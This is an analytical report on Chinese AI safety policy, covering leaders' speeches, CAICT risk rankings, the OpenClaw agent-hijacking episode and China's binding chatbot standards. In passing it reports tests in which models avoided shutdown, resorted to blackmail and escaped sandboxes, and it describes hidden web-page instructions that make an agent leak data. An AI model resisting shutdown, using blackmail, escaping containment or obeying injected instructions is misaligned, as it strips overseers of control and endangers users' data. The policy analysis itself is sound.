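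Anthropic's evidence is the most specific, but its post describes the records without reproducing them, and the company competes with those it accuses. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for chip controls it already supported. The Reuters review is strong evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, though publishing a paper about 5,000 answers is very different from running thousands of false accounts. Reuters found general encouragement of the technique, but no government document instructing companies to copy American models.

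It is unclear how much of the narrowing gap is due to copying. A US official told Reuters that copying was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of Anthropic's count. But DeepSeek had shown that fewer than a million examples from a stronger model can greatly improve a smaller one.

Most of this concerns fairness. Anthropic argues that it also affects safety, because copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since a developer collecting a model's answers about code has little reason to collect its refusals. But any developer can add safeguards before release or leave them out, whether or not it copied another model, so the carelessness lies in releasing an unsafe model, however it was trained.

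The false accounts matter more for judging the companies' character, because companies that secretly broke one set of terms give outsiders a reason to check whether they keep their safety pledges. Colville's view also gets support from Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects.

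If Chinese developers rely heavily on American models to learn from, that would also weaken the common American argument that China would simply race ahead if American developers paused.

### Can a censor also fear catastrophe?

One reply to the sceptics is that a government can want both political control of chatbots and protection from disaster. The CAC's recent work on dangers other than political content supports this. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, notes that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks that when Xi spoke of "loss of control" in July 2026, he probably meant AI systems going wrong. But she sees no clear sign that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' worry that an AI system might pursue goals its makers did not intend.

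Colville could accept nearly all of this. He thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek talks about catastrophic risks, but he disputes the claim that China and the West already mean the same thing by safety. Work on political control does compete with work on catastrophic risks for staff and attention. The CAC's standard requires at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, and people who write questions about Taiwan have less time to write questions about viruses. Large companies could probably do both.

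### What the sceptics still have to show

To show that Chinese safety policy is *mainly* about control and advantage, sceptics need cases in which safety conflicted with those aims. The most telling would be one where regulators approved a politically obedient model that they knew was dangerously good at hacking. Another would be one where officials pressed a developer to release a model it wanted to hold back. Neither Colville nor Remler describes such a case. If the CAC ever blocked an obedient model because it was too dangerous, that would be strong evidence against the sceptical view.

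## The view that Chinese caution grows as Chinese models improve

Many specialists on Chinese policy think that China's concern about AI risk is practical and grows as Chinese models become more capable, and that neither defenders nor sceptics allow for this change. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina forum of July 2026 that while Chinese models lagged, decision makers gave low priority to the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. They thought it was enough to regulate the products. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, she sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift. Leaders used to mention safety briefly at the end of their remarks, but Xi Jinping gave it a prominent place in two speeches that month.

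Lu attributes China's growing caution only partly to the danger of AI. She also thinks Chinese leaders have more reason to reassure foreigners now that Chinese models compete in foreign markets. She leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic and whether action will follow.

Officials who had become afraid of their own country's models would probably test them at home and sometimes block a release, while officials who mainly wanted to reassure customers could only give speeches. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. If she is right, that would be evidence that officials are afraid of the models.

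### Different versions of the view

According to Matt Sheehan, Chinese leaders felt behind after ChatGPT, and the government became less strict. This fits the view that caution grows as Chinese models improve, but in his account caution depends on the gap with the United States. If so, a new American lead could weaken Chinese caution even while Chinese models kept improving.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) put more weight on individual scientists in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They call the creation of CnAISDA a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, though they say it faces substantial obstacles at home. Better models might not have led to such a body without prominent people who wanted one.

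Contributors to Asia Society's China centre disagree about how much has changed. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo describes a "major evolution" in thinking about safety since the previous year's World AI Conference. He thinks China has largely settled the question of whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, found that his contacts close to the regulators still understood safety as security and control of information, and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the companies' priorities. He expects proposals about loss of control to fail and thinks cooperation against hackers and terrorists has better prospects. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, sees more continuity and says Beijing has pursued both regulation and growth since 2023.

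Graylin and Triolo may both be right, because Triolo writes mostly about research institutes and standards bodies, and Graylin mostly about companies and regulators. Graylin also notes that loss of control is gaining attention in some safety institutions. Specialists may have changed their minds before companies and regulators did.

Some of Graylin's contacts argued for a version of this view in which American chip controls make AI less safe, because developers short of computing power cut corners on testing. This is plausible, but they also have an interest in saying so because they want the chips.

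### How a danger moves up the agenda

On the conditional view, growing caution often starts with something a model can do, which specialists then describe to officials. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January report on AI safety governance, describes experiments on American models from the previous year. In one, OpenAI's o3 avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 trials. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in as many as 84 percent of runs when it faced being switched off. Such findings can easily reach officials, because the report's four authors have ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

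The first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control, according to NDTV's *Explained*.

Standards come next. In March 2026 TC260 created a working group for AI safety, which had previously shared a group with subjects such as quantum technology. The group's chairman, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains and tests large models. At the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. Binding rules come last, if at all. In September 2026, two years after the first framework, China was still drafting its mandatory standard for agents.

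Experts can worry about AI risks long before leaders do. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. But AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Xi spoke publicly about loss of control eight months later, though nothing shows that the committee's report influenced him.

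Better Chinese models cannot explain why Chinese institutions first wrote about loss of control, because they did so before DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025. The drafters described AI seeking power in September 2024. According to ChinAI, CAICT's original safety tests, from April 2024, also covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the results CAICT published in 2025 were much narrower. Better models may still explain how urgently officials treat loss of control.

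### How CAICT ranked loss of control

CAICT gave an unusually explicit answer to that question in a report on AI safety published on 24 November 2025. It proposed setting priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. AI Safety in China summarises the result.

| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
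| Medium | Fairly mild but likely, with mature technology | Chatbots that leak data in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Very severe but unlikely soon, with immature technology | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control |
| Low | Limited in reach, or no threat yet to the physical world | Uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage |

CAICT put current problems first, but it also asked for long-term monitoring of loss of control and technical preparation for it. It had practical reasons for this order, since leaks hurt people now and nobody can yet test an AGI. CAICT could, however, test coding models, and it rated two of 15 Chinese ones as high-risk.

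But the method gives too little weight to dangers that have not yet appeared. Near-term likelihood and technological maturity measure much the same thing, so the method marks down a future technology twice. A ranking by expected harm would multiply severity by likelihood. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people would then count as a thousand deaths, far worse than an ordinary data leak, yet CAICT puts the leak first.

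The method also produces the pattern Lu describes. As models come closer to AGI, the scores for likelihood and maturity both rise, so loss of control moves up the list even if nobody at CAICT has changed their mind about how bad it would be.

In its 2026 publications, CAICT changed what it plans to test but did not revise the ranking. In February it released a new version of its safety benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. That is a change from 2025, when it published results only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* mentions coding models, smartphones and the platforms on which companies develop models, among others.

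The January report contains no ranking. In the chapter on technical challenges, CAICT briefly notes that research on superintelligence is moving from theory into early practice, and that scientists warned of its huge potential risks in October 2025. In the closing remarks, CAICT places AI that exceeds human intelligence in the distant future but adds that the dangers deserve close attention. It also makes two admissions that weaken the ranking method it used two months earlier. It says the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate, although the ranking needs a judgement of likelihood. And it concedes that current analyses of AI risk are based on existing technology and on dangers that have already come to light.

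### OpenClaw

Chinese agencies can act quickly once a danger is obvious. In early 2026, many people in China began using OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer and open files and tools across a network. An attacker who hijacks the agent gains the same access.

On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions of OpenClaw carried "relatively high security risks". In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team listed problems including malicious plug-ins and instructions hidden in web pages that trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the software's name, that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

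More detailed guidance followed within weeks. The emergency team wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and uninstalling the software. An industry alliance began testing the security of the cloud services people ran it on. AI Safety in China expects the episode to speed up the agent standards China was already drafting. The joint policy on agents came out in May.

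This was an impressive response to a familiar kind of problem. China already had agencies that dealt with software flaws, and they could tell people to update OpenClaw, restrict its access or remove it. Most of the early measures were advice. They are little evidence of how the same agencies would handle a model that hid what it was doing or copied itself to other machines.

The response to OpenClaw also suggests that the conditional view overemphasizes *Chinese* models. Officials reacted because it had spread among Chinese users, regardless of which model it ran on. Foreign incidents have also prompted official concern. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, cited recent safety tests at "several tech giants" in which frontier models had bypassed their sandboxes (closed test environments) and entered real outside systems, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns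 AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Less than two weeks later, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

So Chinese concern seems to grow as models visibly become more capable, whether those models are Chinese or foreign. It therefore depends less on the success of Chinese companies, but it does not guarantee restraint. An official who fears Mythos may want stronger safeguards on all such models, or may want China to build an equivalent as soon as possible.

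### Acting too late

A government that waits for visible danger may act too late if the danger arrives suddenly. The CAC's framework describes such a case, in which AI makes an unexpected leap in intelligence and then begins to copy itself. CAICT's scores for likelihood and maturity would rise only after the leap, when officials might have little time to act.

Even without a leap in AI capability, some dangers may arrive before China has written rules for them. In April 2026, an international group of scientists that included Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met in London. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports their warning that groups with limited skills could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year. But Zhang has put autonomous AGI 15 to 20 years away. Officials who accept both forecasts would have much less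 time to prepare for the attacks than for AGI.

Delaying regulation is even riskier for open-weight models, because copies cannot be recalled after release. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argued in a paper that such models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They found that China lacks adequate means of assessing these models or tracking their spread, and want a permanent centre to do both. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, and would give the State Council legal power to suspend the most dangerous projects. He concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law now.

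Waiting is safer if someone is monitoring the models closely, and China's monitoring looks weak. Companies choose whether to register for CAICT's tests, and CAICT publishes most results without naming the models. Triolo sees little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release. ChinAI quotes Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor, as saying that the regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

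Other governments also give priority to visible problems. CAICT pointed out in January that France had renamed the 2025 summit on AI safety an "action" summit, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. It saw a worldwide shift from broad dangers to practical problems in industry.

But some foreign lawmakers have acted before a disaster. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control already appears in a California law on frontier AI and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It adds that policymakers still lack a shared, usable understanding of the term. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) similarly found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. Without one, officials may disagree about whether it is time to act.

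Compared with other governments, China therefore looks less unusual, but no safer. In August 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. If Chinese caution grows as Chinese models improve, an escape by a leading Chinese model should worry Beijing more than any American incident. How regulators treat the next Kimi model will be a good test of whether it does.

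## What China's leaders have said about AI risk

China's leaders have talked publicly about AI risk since 2017, but for years they said little more than that AI should be safe and controllable. Their language became stronger in 2025 and again in July 2026, when Xi Jinping told an international audience in Shanghai that AI required measures against loss of control. Such statements are the main public evidence on whether China's leaders see the danger, but the speakers often don't specify which danger they mean.

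### The record up to Davos

In 2017 China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set targets up to 2030 for developing and governing AI. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as specific tools, such as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and factory automation. The plan is therefore poor evidence of what they thought about AI that might escape human control.

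The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. It holds study sessions on various policy subjects roughly every six weeks, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese documents. The leaders called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), a phrase Xi was still using in 2026.

Chinese diplomats used more vivid language abroad. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not turn into "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" (both quoted by MIRI). Zhang was speaking for his government, but as an ambassador he had no authority over its ministries.

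A year later, in July 2024, the party added AI safety to its own plans. A plenum, or full meeting, of its Central Committee adopted a policy document calling for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the Carnegie Endowment's translation. The document was addressed to officials who were expected to carry it out. It grouped AI with biohazards and natural disasters, which suggests that the leaders saw AI as a hazard the state could monitor and contain.

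In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned foreign politicians and executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. He wanted countries to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations so that AI would not become a "Pandora's Box". Ding chairs the party's science and technology commission, so his opinion matters at home. But American chip controls were meant to hold China back, and China would have gained from less competition whether or not he feared the technology.

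### Stronger warnings in 2025 and 2026

When the Politburo took up AI again in April 2025, Xi told its members that the technology posed "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted in DigiChina that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks unprecedented. They added that Xinhua's summary gave safety a whole paragraph, while such high-level documents often give it only a sentence or two. Scott Singer called the remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date.

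Helen Toner of CSET was more struck by how little had changed since earlier party statements. The summary did not mention large language models, AI agents or superintelligence. Zheng Nanning, the expert who lectured the Politburo, works on computer vision and pattern recognition, not on the systems behind the recent boom. The two readings can both be right, because Xi described the risks as greater than before but, as Wagner and Zhou point out, named no particular technology and gave no example of what might go wrong.

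Xi gave two relevant speeches in January 2026. On the 20th he spoke about the new five-year plan to ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School. The party journal *Qiushi* published the text at the end of April. He compared AI to the industrial revolution and the early internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026).

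Ten days later the Politburo studied "future industries", which include quantum technology, biological manufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and AI-controlled robots. Xi told officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, including "technological loss of control" (技术失控), ethical lapses and the misuse of data. He was talking about all of these industries, so "loss of control" could refer to biological manufacturing as easily as to an AI model.

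The phrase comes from the speech itself, which *Qiushi* published about four months after Xinhua's official summary. In that summary, as translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted officials to "guard against related risks".

On 8 July 2026 Xi spoke in Beijing to a joint meeting of China's scientific academies and national science awards. He said that the "double-edged sword" effect of frontier technologies such as AI was "becoming increasingly apparent", according to the text in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That is a fair reading of "increasingly apparent", but Xi mentioned no incident. He made the remark in the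 last of his six points.

The English summary, Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), leaves out Xi's reference to a double-edged sword but includes his call for better monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chinese officials had easy access to the full version. The People's Publishing House issued the speech as a booklet within a week, according to Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026).

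### The Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference (WAIC), which DW reported he was attending for the first time. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand were there, as was the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati told DigiChina that the speech was one of Xi's most significant public statements on AI. Outsiders knew his most detailed earlier remarks, made at study sessions, only from summaries, but the authorities published this speech in full in Chinese and English.

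Near the start of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". He then made four proposals, for openness and innovation, safety, respect between civilisations, and global governance in which the United Nations plays an important role.

Under the second, he asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI (内生和衍生风险). He did not define these terms, but the Chinese words suggest that inherent risks arise from within the technology and secondary risks follow from its use. A design flaw that makes a model behave unpredictably would be an inherent risk, while secondary risks could include job losses or a wave of fraud. Xi would have little reason to mention inherent risks if he worried only about what people do with AI, and Arcesati takes the distinction as a hint that he may be concerned about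 flaws in the models themselves.

He proposed laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Governments prepare for floods and epidemics in much the same way. This approach suits AI less well if a system can hide what it is doing, or if copies of it spread faster than anyone can respond.

The stated aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". But in the same paragraph Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". China has long made this complaint, which Ng and Chan connect with the American-led restrictions that keep some advanced technology out of the country. In his main passage on safety, Xi was therefore also arguing against those restrictions.

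Xi did not use the phrase "loss of control" until his closing remarks. In the official English, he says that, with AI advancing at a staggering speed, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese, he says more pointedly that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly those measures must improve. Here Xi himself comes close to stating the conditional view, since he ties the need for caution to what AI can do. In the same sentence he asks for regulation to be gauged precisely, which a Chinese official could take as a warning against regulating too much as well as too little.

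Elsewhere, the English version makes Xi sound more cautious than the Chinese does. In English, he says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", but in Chinese he says that it gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety and security), which is the party's usual formula.

Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. But Telecom Live's *Move fast, but obey the rules*, citing state media, reports that he had already told party leaders in January that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". That phrase could translate the same Chinese term or a looser one. If the term was the same, Xi used it with his own officials six months before he used it in front of foreigners, which would make his concern more convincing.

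Arcesati is not convinced that the speech referred to machines with unintended goals, and points to an essay that the party's leading theory journal ran the day before. Taken at face value, the essay suggests that the party understands human control more broadly, to include people keeping their own judgement and power in an age of AI. By that definition, a judge who approves every sentence that a program recommends has lost control, even if the program does exactly what its makers intended.

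### How specialists read party texts

Specialists assess a statement like this by considering the speaker's rank, whether the audience was domestic or foreign, where the words appear in the text, whether leaders repeat them, and whether ministries act afterwards.

Drafters choose carefully where each topic appears in a text, so its position matters. The newsletter ChinaTalk compared the summaries of the two AI study sessions and found that in 2025 directing AI towards practical applications had moved into the headline and the opening paragraph. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noticed a similar shift with safety, which leaders used to leave until the end. The choice of lecturer is another clue. Toner drew a conclusion from Zheng's field, and by the same reasoning it may be significant that the lecturer in January 2026 was Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, which had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low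 priority two months earlier.

These questions give different results for two of Xi's own phrases.

| Question | "Monitoring, early warning and emergency response" | "Loss of control" of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it? | Xi | Xi |
| To whom? | The Politburo first, later scientists and foreigners | Foreign leaders and the Chinese public |
| Where in the text? | In April 2025, within a full paragraph on safety | In one clause near the end of the WAIC speech |
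| Has he repeated it? | Yes, with small changes, in four speeches from April 2025 to July 2026 | He applied it to future technologies in general in January 2026, and possibly to AI that month |
| Did officials act afterwards? | TC260 issued guidelines on AI security incidents five months later | TC260 published a new safety framework two months later, but earlier editions already covered the subject |

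Xi told his most senior colleagues that he wanted an emergency system for AI, and he repeated the request for over a year. A standards committee produced part of such a system, but Xi's influence on that work is uncertain because the committee had detailed work plans before he spoke.

Xi's more alarming phrase, "loss of control", is so far weaker evidence of concern. Xinhua's official summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), includes his demand for human control but omits this phrase, so the editors evidently did not consider it one of his main messages. Ministries had already used the phrase in the May guidelines on AI agents, so Xi may have been adopting his specialists' language rather than giving them a new instruction. If he uses the phrase with the Politburo and assigns a ministry to deal with the risk, that will be much better evidence of concern.

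Two phrases from the April 2025 session, "unprecedented development opportunities" and AI as an international public good, reappear at the start of Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which China released at that year's WAIC. This shows that Xi's words reached the diplomats. But drafters routinely copy a leader's language, so documents that quote the same speech are not separate signs of worry.

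The method is also better at showing how serious a message is than what it means. Xi clearly wants a way to respond to AI emergencies, but an official could set one up to handle leaked data and online rumours without ever considering a model that resists being shut down.

### The same leaders want to win

By the same tests, Xi is also clearly enthusiastic about AI. In April 2025, in the session where he spoke of unprecedented risks, he told the Politburo how China could "win superiority in the field of AI", in CSET's translation. Paul Triolo, writing for DigiChina, summed up the message as "game on for AI supremacy". In January 2026 Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making" transformation and urged them to remove bottlenecks with a "whole-of-nation" effort. Ten days later, in the speech where he warned of technological loss of control, he also called for extraordinary measures to end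 China's dependence on foreign technology in key fields.

He also devotes much of the leadership's time to the subject. About a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions have dealt with technology, compared with around 15 percent between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes a group of "accelerationist advisors" who encourage him and see technology as the answer to China's economic troubles, though it also finds sceptics who think much of the money spent on it is wasted.

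Some of Xi's calls for caution are about wasteful investment rather than safety. In January he told the ministers not to "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once". He was telling provinces not to copy one another's investments, at a time when China had idle data centres, but the remark sounds like a safety warning when quoted alone.

A government can consistently want a technology and fear its accidents. At WAIC, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". In their speeches, China's leaders don't say which should take priority when the country cannot have both.

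That choice is unavoidable with open-weight models, since nobody can recall them after release. At WAIC Xi nevertheless called on countries to "encourage open source" as part of his first proposal, ahead of the one on safety. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China found this notable because people had speculated that Chinese companies would soon stop publishing their best models. Rising training costs make closed models more attractive to companies that need revenue, and releasing models becomes more dangerous as their abilities grow. She concludes that Xi isn't ready to give up open source, partly because the popularity of Chinese models abroad gives China a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

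Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference and said the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would make it the largest open-source model in the world. In his speech, Xi did not ask companies to test such models for dangerous abilities before publishing them, nor did he set a limit beyond which they should not publish. His support for open source is the best example so far of a conflict between safety and national advantage, and he gave no sign at WAIC that he would give up any national advantage for the sake of safety. Regulators may still impose limits that he chose not to announce publicly.

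### What outsiders cannot know

Outsiders have no access to the leaders' private discussions. Xinhua reported that Yu Xiaohui explained the subject and offered recommendations at the January 2026 study session, and that the members listened carefully and held a discussion. It did not report what he recommended or what anyone asked him, so it is unclear whether he described experiments in which models resisted being switched off or talked only about factories.

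In 2026, Xinhua left Xi's sharpest warnings out of its short accounts of three speeches. The full texts of the 2018 and 2025 AI sessions could contain similar warnings. So a researcher who relies on summaries will probably underestimate how often Xi mentions serious risks, though the summaries may also leave out equally strong demands for speed.

Observers have so little evidence of Xi's views on AI risk that they have to guess. In August 2024 The Economist asked, in *Is Xi an AI doomer?*, whether Xi had joined those who expect AI to bring catastrophe. It reported that China's elite was split over AI and saw signs in public texts, including that summer's plenum document, that Xi was listening to the worried side. The magazine inferred this from official wording and did not report any private remarks by Xi. Less than a year later it published *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in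 the AI race*. Xi may have changed his mind after DeepSeek's success, or he may have both worried about AI and wanted to beat America at it all along.

The magazine also reported that Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, warned Xi about catastrophic AI risks when they met in Beijing in July 2023. That was three years before Xi spoke in Shanghai about loss of control. Whether the warning persuaded him is unknown.

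## What Chinese law requires of AI developers

Leaders' speeches do little for safety until officials turn them into binding rules. China has written many AI rules since 2022. Most of the binding ones apply when a company offers a service to the public, and they mainly concern what the service shows its users. The official documents that discuss weapons, self-copying AI and loss of control are guidance, which companies can ignore without breaking the law.

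### Which documents bind

| Kind of document | Whom it binds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone it covers | Cybersecurity Law (revised October 2025) |
| Regulation, usually called "provisions" or "measures" | Companies, which regulators can punish | Recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023), generative AI (2023), labelling (2025), ethics review (2026), AI companions (2026) |
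| Mandatory standard | Companies | Format of AI labels (2025), agent safety (in drafting) |
| Recommended standard | Nobody, on paper | Basic safety requirements for generative AI (2025) |
| Policy document | Government agencies, which it directs | AI agents (May 2026) |
| Guidance | Nobody | AI Safety Governance Framework (first published in 2024), incident response (2025) |

The regulation on recommendation algorithms covers software that chooses what people see in news feeds and online shops. Services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the CAC, and later rules reuse this filing system. The regulation on synthetic media added a requirement to label generated faces, voices and video. Since September 2025, separate labelling rules have required a visible mark on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

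China's main regulation for chatbots is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven central government agencies issued it in July 2023, and it took effect that August. It makes companies legally responsible for what their models produce. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report the problem. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, regulators can have it blocked.

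The Cybersecurity Law ranks above all these regulations but requires less of AI developers. Its October 2025 revision added an article in which the state promises to support AI research and improve its monitoring of risks. AI Safety in China found no new obligations for developers in the article.

The newest regulation covers AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026. Four other agencies signed the final version, including the Ministry of Public Security, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) confirms that the regulation took effect on 15 July.

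Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to serve children under 14. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* reports that they must also give users an easy way to leave. The draft would have required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires companies only to take "necessary intervention measures" and to alert a guardian or emergency contact. According to AI Safety in China, companies would have struggled to meet the original requirement at scale. So China can write binding rules in about seven months against a danger that has little to do with politics, though it may soften them to suit industry.

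A recommended standard can matter almost as much as a regulation. The 2023 measures require a security assessment but do not explain how a company can pass it. In early 2024, TC260 issued a technical document that, according to SESEC, set clear criteria for the assessment. That document became the basis of a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation issued as a recommended standard in April 2025 and which took effect that November. A company that ignored the standard would break no law, but it would need some other way to persuade the CAC that its chatbot was safe.

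### One chatbot from training data to launch

Suppose a company wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public and follows the 31-risk standard that Colville used as evidence for the sceptical view.

The company first samples each possible source of training data, such as a website or a published dataset. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect data from that source. After collecting the data, it samples again, applies the same limit, and then filters everything it plans to use. The people who write or grade training examples must first pass a test, and nobody may review their own work.

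During training, the company has to treat safe output as one of its main measures of quality. It also checks regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

The company then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also writes two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the chatbot should refuse to answer and one that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would not pass. For example, a chatbot should refuse to write a call to overthrow the party but should explain how the national legislature works.

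The standard gives these pass marks:

| What is tested | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data of each type | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to the general test questions | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent acceptable in each check |
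| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

Outsiders tend to quote two figures, 96 percent for data and 95 percent for refusals. Both are correct, but they come from an appendix of suggested test methods marked "for reference". The main text contains the 5 percent limit on bad data from any one source and the 90 percent pass mark for answers.

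Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The company providing the service can hire an outside firm to do the assessment, according to the Reuters report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Prothom Alo, 2026). Regulators may also ask the company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

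Under the standard, the company should monitor what users type after launch, suspend service to those who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and reassess the model after any important update. The standard also suggests keeping a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated every week.

### What the tests look for

The 31 risks fall into five groups, and the standard asks for more questions about some than about others.

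| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
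| Failures in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | Gross errors, useless answers | 20 |

Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly political: inciting subversion, inciting separatism, and harming China's security, interests or image. Others, such as promoting terrorism or violence, would worry any government. The group therefore includes much of the censorship, but not everything in it is political censorship.

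Only one of the 31 risks, endangering someone's physical or mental health, directly concerns injury. A company can meet the minimum with 20 questions about it in a set of 2,000. The refusal test doesn't have to include any such questions, because it must cover only the first two groups of risks. The list does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

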